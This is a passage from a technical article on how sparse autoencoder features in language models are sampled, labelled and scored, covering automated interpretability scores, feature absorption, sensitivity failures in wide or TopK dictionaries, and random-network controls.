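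|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 3% | 0 of 300 | 0% |
| Above half the maximum | 500 | 50% | 50 of 300 | 77% |
| Strength 9 only | 100 | 100% | 200 of 300 | 93% |

With the strictest threshold, the label is always right, but it misses two thirds of the lighthouse passages. Aizi makes this point about a safety alarm built on the code-error feature, where raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. The last column shows that hiding the weak firings also removes most of what this feature adds to the model's activations, because each one contributes little but there are so many. A reader who hides them can clearly explain only a small part of the computation. Some tokens may have no strongly firing features at all, and Aizi wanted to know how many have at least one.

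Keeping every firing has drawbacks too. The label must then cover all 10,000 cases, which here probably means a vague label or none, and the reader loses a true observation about the strongest hundred. The strong firings are enough to find a clear case of a concept, but claiming that a feature is safe to delete, or that a concept is absent when the feature doesn't fire, requires examining the weak ones as well.

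Dictionary design can also remove weak firings before anyone reads them. TopK effectively sets small activations to zero, and Gao and colleagues tested whether this makes random firings cleaner. They used an automatic method that summarises a feature as a set of short word patterns. The method takes a passage on which the feature fires, cuts it to the shortest ending that still activates the feature at least half as strongly, and replaces words that make no difference with wildcards. They built the patterns from up to 16 random firings and checked them against 16 others.

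On GPT-2 small, at equal width and similar L0, the patterns for TopK features matched more than 1.5 times the share of new firings that the patterns for plain ReLU features matched. Precision, the share of pattern matches on which the feature fires, stayed above 0.9 times the ReLU figure. The researchers took this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious firings. The result covers only features simple enough for word patterns, and TopK evidently didn't eliminate spurious firings, since the GPT-4 dictionary that had so many of them is a TopK dictionary.

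### Sampling the whole range

The usual remedy is to draw examples from every range of activation strength, and from several kinds of text. This works only if the reader also knows how many firings each range contains. Suppose a page shows 20 examples of the lighthouse feature at each of its three strengths. On average about 28 of the 60 will concern lighthouses, which looks like nearly half. The true share weights each range by its size:

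$$p = \sum_b w_b\, p_b = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 0.375 + 0.95 \times 0.005 \approx 0.03$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of all firings that fall in range $b$, and $p_b$ is the share of those that fit the label. Aizi complained that Anthropic's pages sample from evenly spaced intervals of strength rather than from deciles, which would each hold a tenth of the firings. He asked for each interval's percentage of the total, which is the missing $w_b$.

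Deciles alone would not be ideal either. Only about a quarter of the 1,000 firings in the lighthouse feature's top decile concern lighthouses, so a reader might never notice that the strongest hundred all do. Evenly spaced intervals with the percentages printed beside them show both facts.

A modest sample can still miss a feature's rare second meaning. If that meaning accounts for 5% of the feature's firings, 20 random examples will include no case of it 36% of the time. A reader needs about 300 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing a meaning that accounts for 1% of firings. Using several text collections helps only with the kinds of text they include.

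Some labelling mistakes can't be detected from activating examples alone, however carefully they are sampled. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Every activating example contains "stop", so a reader could label the feature "stop" and find that all the examples fit the label. The error shows up only in passages such as "the bus stop", where the feature doesn't fire. Gao and colleagues call this an illusion of interpretability too, and warn that it gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Activating examples also don't show how reliably a feature fires on similar text, as Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*.

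Twenty examples for each of GPT-4's 16 million features would come to 320 million passages, so researchers have largely handed the reading to language models.

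## Letting a language model label and grade features

In the automated method, one language model reads a feature's activating examples and writes a label. A second model, or the same one in a fresh conversation, then uses only the label to predict where the feature will fire in new text. The automated interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activations.

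*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, established the approach that later work followed. GPT-4 labelled each neuron, then used the label to guess the neuron's activation on every token of a passage. The label's score was the correlation between the guessed and true activations, and this method is known as simulation scoring. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. A little over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

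Guessing token by token is expensive. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, estimated in July 2024 that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features, and its own pipeline $1,300. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* says the OpenAI and EleutherAI systems dominate practice, and also puts EleutherAI's at about 150 times cheaper. When the same model does the grading, it is 5 to 30 times cheaper.

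### EleutherAI's pipeline

The full account is by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They worked mainly with dictionaries for two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, in three steps:

1. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature fired. In Gemma's larger dictionaries, which have 131,000 features, an average of 15% never fired on this text and so could not get a label.
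2. They showed Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, with markers around the firing tokens and the activation strengths listed below, and asked for a short description.
3. They gave the description to a scoring model, usually Llama 70B again, along with a mix of new passages. Their main comparisons cover just over 500 features, each with 100 activating passages (ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths) and 100 random passages on which the feature is silent.

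Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Grading costs far more, because the scoring model has to read so many passages.

Choosing the 40 passages from the whole range of strengths worked slightly better over all the features than choosing only the strongest examples, but the better choice varied by feature. For one feature, the strongest examples produced the label "the concept of a buffer", while examples from the whole range produced a label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy". With the wider label, 93% of whole-passage predictions were right, compared with 74% for the narrower one. For another feature, the strongest examples were about food, often leftovers, and the label based on them scored 89%. Examples from the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and possession, which scored 54%.

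### What the scores measure

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier that should separate passages where the feature fires from passages where it doesn't. Three of their scores test this in different ways. The costs below are for 100 passages per feature, with Llama 70B as the scoring model except in the embedding row.

| Score | Task | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage | $588 |
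| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label | $676 |
| Embedding | Turn the label and passages into vectors and rank the passages by similarity to the label | About $50 |
| Simulation, for comparison | Guess the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 |

The embedding score is the probability that a random activating passage is closer to the label than a random non-activating one, so a label no better than chance scores 0.5. The surprisal score measures whether a language model predicts the activating passages better when given the label.

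A label can score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection. One Gemma feature fires mostly on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because", and its label begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, since the scoring model could recognise a marked "is" as a linking verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, below chance, because so many passages contain a linking verb somewhere. The fuzzing score alone would not have shown that the label describes the context badly, even though it describes the token well.

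Intervention scoring looks at what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words to do with reputation, although they could find no simple description of the text that activates it. Its detection score was only 0.6. To score such a feature, they force it to be more active while the model writes up to eight tokens, then ask how much more likely the label $z$ seems to a scoring model that has read the result:

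$$S = \text{average of}\ \big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

If the label's probability rises from 1% to 4%, the difference in log probability is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The researchers compare features only at a fixed size of intervention, because a large enough intervention makes a model produce the same output every time, and that output is easy to describe whatever the feature. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so some features that look meaningless from their activating examples may clearly affect the output.

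On the main two scores, features did better than neurons:

| What the label describes | Fuzzing (median) | Detection (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
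| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The neuron rows count only the most active neurons on each token, which helped the neurons, but they still scored clearly lower. A good score doesn't prove that the model learned the feature, since features from random networks can also score well. The labeller doesn't seem to be limiting the scores here either. On 100 features, labels written by a person scored 0.75 and 0.74, almost exactly the same as Llama's.

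### Working out one detection score

Suppose a feature is labeled "baking bread", and the scoring model gets 20 passages in random order. The feature fires in ten of them.

| | Judge says it fires | Judge says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires (10 passages) | 8 | 2 |
| Feature is silent (10 passages) | 1 | 9 |

The two misses might be a passage about "a stiff levain" and one about leaving something "to prove overnight". The false alarm might be a news item about a bakery closing. Using the label, the judge correctly identifies 80% of the activating passages, which is its recall, and correctly rejects 90% of the others. The detection score, also called balanced accuracy, is the average of the two, 0.85. Always answering yes would score 0.5.

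With so few passages, one changed verdict moves the score by 0.05. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses five activating and five random texts per feature, so one changed verdict moves a feature's score by 0.1. That is reasonable for an average over the 100 features it samples in each layer, but too coarse to reveal much about any single feature.

### Rare features and false alarms

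Half of the passages in the bread test were activating ones. In ordinary text almost none are. Suppose the feature fires on 1 token in 10,000, and the label has the same 80% recall and 10% false alarm rate when the judge applies it token by token. In a million tokens, the feature fires on 100. The judge flags 80 of those, and also 99,990 of the 999,900 tokens on which the feature is silent. The share of flagged tokens on which the feature really fires is the label's precision:

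$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.0001}{0.8 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0008$$

So the label is right on about 1 in 1,250 of the tokens it flags, even though its balanced score is 0.85. For passages of 32 tokens, it is right on only about 1 in 40 of those it flags, assuming each firing falls in a different passage.

If the judge recognises the concept correctly, the label's recall equals the feature's specificity, and the label's precision equals the feature's sensitivity. A balanced test can make a label look specific to one feature even when the feature responds to only a tiny fraction of what the label describes.

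A false alarm rate of 10% is high for a concrete label like "baking bread", and more plausible for one about linking verbs. For the label to have a precision of 50%, its false alarm rate would have to be about 8 in 100,000, which is too low to measure with 100 silent passages. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on those passages, the true rate could still be nearly 3%, which would put the precision at about 0.3%.

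More random passages would help with this, but they are also too easy. Few of them would contain the word "stop", for example, so the test would hardly ever show that "stop" is too broad a label for the "don't stop" feature. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking counterexamples from passages where a similar feature fires. Delisle and Tan now do this, adding as many as 50 passages where the tested feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active.

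Harder passages also matter because many features have the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined a dictionary in which the ten most common labels cover 38.9% of the labelled features, and about 100 features are called "plural nouns". Each of these 100 features could score 0.95 on detection, but we couldn't tell from the scores how they differ.

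Fuzzing has its own loophole, because the position of the marks can reveal the right answer without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The activating passages there are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest firing, so the ninth token is almost always marked. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked, regardless of the label, gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the grading. The models probably didn't rely on this rule much, since their answers rarely matched it in the few cases where it was wrong. But a judge that did rely on it would give excellent scores to nonsense labels.

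### Do model judges agree with people?

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages, on a four-point scale. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.32 for embedding, the score that takes the least compute.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's judgments with those of three annotators in *C2R*, a paper on a training method that reduces splitting and absorption. For each of 30 features, the annotators read the activating passages, wrote their own summary, and predicted whether the feature would fire on 15 new passages, for a total of 450 predictions per person. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average. The correlation between the resulting scores was 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

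These two figures can look inconsistent, but one counts passages and the other compares features. Take ten invented features with 15 passages each:

| Number of features | Model's correct predictions | Person's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 15 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 (same mistake) |

The model and the person disagree on 4 passages out of 150, a match rate of 97.3%. But the correlation between their scores is only 0.2, because all the scores are 14 or 15 and a single disagreement can reverse the order of two features. If we add an eleventh feature with a useless label, on which both make the same seven mistakes, the match rate rises only slightly, to 97.6%, but the correlation jumps to 0.95.

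Something similar probably happened in the real study, since average scores for four of the five dictionary designs were between 0.91 and 0.92. The match rate supports using GPT-5-mini to judge individual passages. The correlation better shows whether it ranks features as a person would, and 0.74 from 30 features leaves a fair amount of room for disagreement about features with similar scores. Since the annotators wrote their own summaries, the study also tests the whole process and not only the judge. The agreement is weak evidence that the model and the annotators would agree on near misses, because both can easily reject an unrelated passage.

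A model may also favour labels it wrote itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think yes-or-no predictions reduce it, since the judge isn't rating the label's quality. Delisle and Tan are more cautious and have two models from different companies write labels and grade each other's.

### Bad features and bad labels

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, subtitled *Why Bad Descriptions Happen to Good Features*, use four measures to tell whether a noisy feature or a careless label is behind a low score:

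- Clarity: a language model writes passages from the label alone. Does the feature fire more strongly on them than on ordinary text?
- Responsiveness: in ordinary text, does the feature fire more strongly on passages that express the concept than on passages that don't?
- Purity: how much of the feature's strong firing is on the concept, as opposed to something else?
- Faithfulness: when researchers change the feature's activation, does the model write more about the concept?

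To measure clarity, the researchers compare every written passage with every ordinary one. If the written passage activates the feature more strongly in a share $q$ of the pairs, clarity is $|2q - 1|$. A share of 90% gives 0.8, and a share of 50%, the level expected by chance, gives 0.

One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having several wins under your belt, but its label is just "belt". When the feature fires in ordinary text, the word is there, so responsiveness and purity are high. But a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't make the feature fire, so clarity is low. This combination suggests a problem with the label. Low purity is harder to interpret, because it could come from a feature with several meanings or from a label that is too broad.

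Puri and colleagues found a cluster of features with low clarity and reasonable purity in Gemma Scope's dictionaries. To test the labels more directly, they kept the 16,000-feature dictionary and changed only the labels. Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.43 for clarity and 0.60 for purity, and their own averaged 0.57 and 0.69. The choice of labelling model made a larger difference. Average purity was 0.35 with labels from the very small Llama-3.2-1B and 0.73 with labels from GPT-4o. The features were the same in both cases, so much of what looked like polysemanticity was bad labelling. The comparison with Neuronpedia slightly favours the new labels, because the researchers had used FADE to improve their prompts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* goes further and argues in its title that pipeline choices account for most of the variation in scores.

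Tian and colleagues found the same problem in a different way. They looked at eight randomly chosen features that had automated scores of 0.6 or less but fired reliably on new text written to resemble their activating examples. Most looked interpretable, and discarding every feature with a low score would have removed them.

### Labellers that run experiments

A labeller that only reads activating examples can't find out where a feature stops firing. OpenAI had already improved its neuron labels in 2023 by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the labels after seeing the activations. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, turned this into a longer loop, with GPT-5 in every role:

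1. It reads the ten strongest examples and proposes several explanations.
2. For each explanation, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature.
3. The system runs the sentence through the model and measures the feature's actual activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another sentence, and finally combines the accepted explanations into one label.

SAGE can test a feature's label on near misses, which random passages almost never contain. One feature had the Neuronpedia label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". Another feature supposedly concerned locks in multithreaded code. SAGE confirmed this in several programming languages and checked that "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate the feature.

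Han and colleagues tested 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models, against labels that GPT-5 had written in one pass. They measured how often sentences written from the label pushed the feature above half of its highest known activation. Averaged over the 12 layers, this rate rose from 30% to 59%. The correlation between simulated and true activations on unseen text rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71, and in one layer it didn't rise.

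The larger gain is on the task that SAGE practises, writing sentences that activate the feature. That test also can't penalise a label that is too narrow. If a feature fired on both "can't" and "couldn't", a label that mentioned only "can't" would still produce successful sentences every time. The smaller gain in correlation is probably a better estimate of how much the labels improved, although both figures are rough with only ten features per layer.

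Each turn of the loop uses about 26,500 tokens, whereas EleutherAI's 2024 pipeline needed about 1,000 to label a feature once. That is too many for dictionaries with millions of features, but may be acceptable for the few features a study relies on. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tries to avoid this token use by training a model specifically to write labels. The model is first trained on Neuronpedia's default labels, so it has to unlearn any mistakes they contain.

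## Features that stay silent when they should fire

A feature labelled "harmful requests" that fires on only half of all harmful requests is a poor detector, even if the examples it fires on appear to fit the label. To measure a feature's sensitivity, researchers need text on which it should fire, which Tian and colleagues generated with a language model.

### Writing new text for a feature

The test has three steps:

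1. The researchers ran 2 million tokens of text through the model and collected 15 activating examples for each feature. Ten were the strongest, and they drew the other five at random with a preference for stronger firings. They cut each example down to the firing token and ten tokens on either side.
2. They showed GPT-4.1-mini the 15 snippets, with the firing tokens marked, and asked for ten new ones that kept what the snippets had in common and varied in the same ways.
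3. They ran the new texts through the model. The feature's sensitivity is the share of them on which it fired.

GPT-4.1-mini received no label. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general.

The researchers left out features with fewer than 15 activating examples. They also left out features that stopped activating on more than a tenth of their examples when the examples were shortened, since a feature that needs a long context would fail to activate on any short text.

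The main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features and an L0 of 107. Of 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 passed the filters. Most had high sensitivity, but scores ranged from 0 to 1. Among the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

With only ten texts per feature, some low scores could be due to chance. If every one of the 1,347 features fired on 85% of suitable texts, about 13 would score 0.5 or less by chance, but almost certainly none would score 0.2 or less. Chance therefore does not explain most of the low scores. The correlation between sensitivity and the automated score was only 0.24, so a good label is weak evidence that a feature fires reliably.

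The chance calculation assumes that the ten texts fail independently. If GPT-4.1-mini misread the theme, all ten could fail together, and the failures would be wrongly attributed to the feature. The researchers checked for this with 102 ratings. In each, a rater saw several activating examples of a well-labelled feature and one new text, without knowing where the new text came from.

| Source of the new text | Ratings | Result |
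|---|---|---|
| A real activating example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" from the others |
| Written for the feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one "unrelated" |
| Written for some other feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The texts that failed to activate their features looked almost as good as real examples, which is fairly strong evidence that the features, not the texts, caused the failures. One remaining artefact is that about 30% of the new texts had five or fewer tokens before the word that should have activated the feature, and failures were more common in those texts. Eight well-labelled features never fired on their new texts, and the researchers think the lack of preceding text could explain three of them.

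### Wider dictionaries miss more

Across 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries, average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 at a width of 65,000 to between 0.85 and 0.87 at a width of one million, so the share of misses roughly doubled, from about 7% to about 14%. Tian and colleagues then tested seven dictionary designs on two models, at widths from 4,000 to 65,000. Sensitivity fell with width in every design, including Matryoshka dictionaries, which were meant to cope better with scale.

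The trend held when the researchers gave every dictionary the same mix of common and less common features, and when they loosened or tightened the rule for shortened examples. But their filters removed 51% of the sampled features at the narrowest Gemma Scope width and 79% at the widest, so the averages cover about half of the narrowest dictionary and about a fifth of the widest. The test excludes features too rare to supply 15 examples, and rare features make up much of what a wide dictionary adds.

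### The word "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a known cause of some of these misses. They used a task with a clear right answer, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete the same sentence for a new word. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies the letter from the model's activations. Then they looked for the feature whose direction best matched the probe's.

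In one dictionary of 16,000 features, feature 6510 was the best match for words that start with S. It fires on most of them, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the feature's firings that fall on S words) and recall (the share of S words on which it fires). Feature 6510 does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085 fires instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, and anyone reading its page would label it "short".

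To find out where the model gets the letter, the researchers switched off one feature at a time and measured how far the score for "S" fell relative to the other letters. Switching off feature 1085 lowered it by more than 6, and no other feature had an effect above 0.5. After they removed only the part of feature 1085's direction that lies along the S probe, switching off the rest had no significant effect. So on this word the "short" feature carries the information that the word starts with S.

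Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It requires a hierarchy in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S.

### Why training rewards the gap

Suppose the model has two neurons, where $(1, 0)$ stands for "starts with S" and $(0, 1)$ for "short". The activation is then $(1, 0)$ for "sand" and $(1, 1)$ for "short". Each feature that fires adds a penalty of 0.1.

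| | Clean dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the S feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the "short" feature | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Features firing on "sand" | S | S |
| Features firing on "short" | S and "short" | "short" only |
| Loss on "sand" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss on "short" | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the absorbing dictionary. Its encoder keeps the S feature silent on "short" by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives a score of 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short". If 100 tokens in every 1,000 start with S and five of those are "short", absorption lowers the total penalty from 10.5 to 10.0.

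Training can also reach this point gradually. Chanin and colleagues prove it for a penalty on the sum of the strengths. Let $\delta$ be the share of the S direction that has moved into the "short" feature, from 0 to 1. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability of S alone, the expected sum of strengths is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

Reconstruction is perfect at every value of $\delta$, so each step towards full absorption lowers the loss. In the example, the sum falls from 0.105 to 0.100. In the proof, the absorbing direction can grow longer than 1. If directions had a fixed length, the "short" feature would have to fire at about 1.41, which is still less than the 2 required with the clean dictionary.

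The researchers saw the same thing in artificial data with four planted features. When all four occurred independently, the dictionary recovered them perfectly. When they changed one feature so that it occurred only alongside another, the dictionary's feature for the general concept stopped firing wherever the specific one was present. If the strength of the general concept varied, its feature often still fired but weakly, at 0.22 instead of 1.00 in one case. A variant of TopK, which has no sparsity penalty, also showed absorption, because each slot that absorption frees can be used to improve reconstruction.

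### How often absorption happens

The absorption rate for a letter is the share of words, out of those the probe classifies correctly, on which every main feature for that letter is silent and one other feature clearly supplies the letter. A feature clearly supplies the letter if it points at least slightly along the probe's direction and switching it off has a much larger effect than switching off any other feature. Suppose the probe is right on 1,000 words, the main feature is silent on 200 of them, and a single absorbing feature turns up for 60 of those 200. The absorption rate is 6%, although the main feature misses 20% of the words.

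Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They plot the rates but don't report an average. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. They varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

The measure probably understates the problem, since it ignores cases where two features share the absorption or where the main feature still fires weakly. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. After that, the model has moved information about the letter to the position where it writes its answer, so switching off features on the word itself no longer has much effect.

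Absorption is consistent with the decline in sensitivity as dictionaries get wider, because a wider dictionary has more specific features that can fire in place of general ones. Nobody has measured how much of the decline absorption explains.

### Losing a place in a TopK dictionary

In a TopK dictionary, a feature can also go silent because other features take the $k$ highest scores. Suppose $k$ is 3 and a feature ranks third with a score of 2.02, just ahead of another at 2.00. A small change of wording moves the scores to 2.01 and 2.03. The feature scores almost the same as before, but it now ranks fourth, so the dictionary sets it to zero.

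Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with paraphrases in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They had GPT-4o reword short texts, then checked whether each feature active on the original was still active on the new version. They trained dictionaries for GPT-2 small at three widths and three values of $k$, which they call the active budget, with three runs of each combination.

| $k$ | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a gap under 0.01 at the cut-off |
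|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary width made almost no difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as $k$ grew, so choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction error would have led to a less reliable one.

Increasing $k$, the number of features allowed to fire, makes features more likely to disappear when the text is paraphrased, because scores bunch together further down the ranking and the gap at the cut-off shrinks. A larger $k$ also lets in weaker firings, which then count in the test. In the main dictionary, the firings closest to the cut-off disappeared from the paraphrase 94% of the time, while those furthest above it disappeared 0.6% of the time.

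Competition can't be the whole explanation, though. Huang and colleagues note that with a large $k$ the cut-off is often below zero. On texts where it is, every feature with a positive score is kept, so a feature goes silent because its own score has fallen.

These results also fit poorly with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity tends to rise with the number of active features. The two tests differ in several ways. The paraphrase test averages all the tokens of a text into one vector, although the dictionaries learned from single tokens. It also defines "rare" features as those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, which excludes the 74% or so of live features in the main dictionary that fire less often. Until someone runs both tests on the same dictionaries, I would not treat a smaller $k$ as a general fix.

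The proposed repair adds a term to the training loss. For each feature $i$ that is active on the original text, let $a_i$ be its score on the paraphrase, and let $B$ be a soft average of the eight scores just below the cut-off there. The extra loss is

$$0.004 \times \text{average of } \max\big(0,\ 0.01 - (a_i - B)\big)$$

so training pushes the feature to stay ahead of the rivals most likely to replace it. On texts that played no part in choosing these settings, rare-feature sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction barely changed. On the same kind of dictionary for two other models, the gain was 1.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8.

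Simply forcing a wider gap at the cut-off halved the share of texts crowded near it, but sensitivity fell, reconstruction error quadrupled, and more than a quarter of the features never fired. The repair that worked did not reduce the crowding. It also uses paraphrases for both training and testing, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether the steadier features are easier to interpret.

### Photographs that differ in one detail

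Paraphrases change many things at once. With images, researchers can change one thing and leave the rest alone. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built two sets of image pairs with an image-editing model:

- synCUB has 2,933 pairs of bird photographs in which one attribute changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted.
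- synCOCO has 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which one kind of object disappears, such as an umbrella.

A classifier flagged doubtful edits, and people inspected the flagged pairs. For synCOCO, they also inspected every pair they kept. In a blind recheck of synCUB pairs the classifier had passed, people rejected 10.7%, so about a tenth of those edits may be faulty.

The test first uses human annotations of the original photographs to match each attribute with a group of up to three features that together fire when it is present. It then measures how the groups change across the edited pairs. If an edit replaces stripes with spots, the "spots" group should switch on and the "stripes" group should switch off. The score is the average change in the group for the added attribute minus the average change in the group for the removed one. Suppose that over 100 of these pairs the "spots" group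 switches on in 40 and off in 5, a change of +0.35, and the "stripes" group switches off in 45 and on in 5, a change of −0.40. The score is 0.75 out of a possible 2. The score falls both when a group stays silent on an added attribute and when a group keeps firing after its attribute is removed, so a low score can reflect poor sensitivity, poor specificity or both.

The dictionaries had 128 to 4,096 features and worked on activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. On everyday scenes with CLIP, the match with annotations improved as dictionaries grew, then levelled off. The response to edits improved up to about 512 or 1,024 features, then got worse in three of the four designs. A larger dictionary could therefore match the annotations on existing photographs better but respond less well when an object was removed.

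The finding has exceptions. In the same experiment, Matryoshka dictionaries kept improving up to 2,048 features, though they scored lower overall, and JumpReLU dictionaries declined only at the largest size. With DINOv2 the declines were milder, and on birds the largest Matryoshka dictionaries did best. Overfitting may explain part of the decline on birds, where two designs reconstructed unseen photographs worse as their dictionaries grew. It is less likely to explain the decline on everyday scenes, where reconstruction kept improving.

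### What a feature page leaves out

Readers can't find these failures on a feature's page, however carefully they read, because the page shows only passages on which the feature fires. Suppose one feature fires on all 1,000 mentions of watermelons in a corpus, and another fires on only 600 of them. Every example on both pages is about watermelons, and showing 200 examples instead of 20 wouldn't help. Sampling weak firings wouldn't help either, because the second feature doesn't fire at all on the passages it misses.

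Absorption isn't visible on either feature's page. The page for feature 6510 doesn't include "short", and the page for feature 1085 doesn't show that the feature matters for spelling. Detection scoring could in principle catch a miss, but the passages it uses where the feature doesn't fire are usually random and seldom contain the concept.

To find cases where a feature should fire but doesn't, a researcher needs a list of positive cases that was made without using the feature. Spelling provides this list for features that detect a word's first letter, and human annotations provide it for features that detect birds. Most features have no such list, so a language model has to write the cases.

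### Is the label just too broad?

Sometimes the feature is fine and only its label is too broad. Chanin and colleagues found two features for the letter L in one dictionary, one for lowercase and one for capitals. Each misses many L words but needs only a narrower label. The same is true of some of the features that stopped firing when the text was paraphrased. A feature for the word "rally" should go silent when the paraphrase uses a different word, as Huang and colleagues accept.

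The defence works less well for "short". An accurate label for feature 6510 would be something like "starts with S, except for 'short' and other words that have a feature of their own". The exceptions depend on what else is in the dictionary, so a dictionary of a different width would have different ones. The model still handles "short" as a word that starts with S, so the accurate label would not describe a distinction that the model makes.

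Tian and colleagues designed their test without labels to avoid this dispute. To defend a feature that failed the test, someone would need a narrower label that separates its activating examples from texts that raters mostly couldn't tell apart from them. Such a distinction could exist, since the snippets are short and the model may respond to something subtle, but people would be unlikely to find it by reading the feature's page.

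With images, the labels can also be too narrow. One group of features matched to "orange upperparts" also fired on birds with orange underparts. Klotz and colleagues suggest that these features represent orange plumage in general, a coherent concept that the annotators divided by body part. A low score in such a case is due as much to the annotation as to the feature.

Someone who uses a feature to detect a concept will miss the silent cases whether the feature or its label is wrong. Chanin and colleagues found that an ordinary linear probe detected first letters better than the matching features in every dictionary they compared it with.

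## Random networks and random dictionaries that score well

A feature can fit its label and fire reliably without reflecting anything the model learned. Researchers test for this with a null control, repeating the whole measurement on something that has learned nothing. If the score is just as high there, a high score isn't evidence of learning.

Suppose 80% of the features from a trained network pass some threshold, and so do 76% of the features from a random one. Passing then multiplies the odds that a feature came from the trained network by 80/76, or about 1.05, so a 50% chance becomes 51%. If only 8% of the random network's features passed, the factor would be 10, and a 50% chance would become 91%. In the first case, a different test would be needed to show that the trained network's features are meaningful, but the result would not show that they are meaningless.

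Two studies have run controls of this kind, one by removing what the language model had learned and the other by removing part of what the dictionary had learned.

### A language model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the normal models and four altered versions. The alterations involve the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model.

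| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | Used the model's weights from before training began |
| Re-randomised | Replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Did the same, but left the trained token vectors alone |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred |

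In the noise control, the word "dog" enters the model as a different vector each time it appears, so a feature has nothing consistent to respond to. A sensible score should drop to chance in this control.

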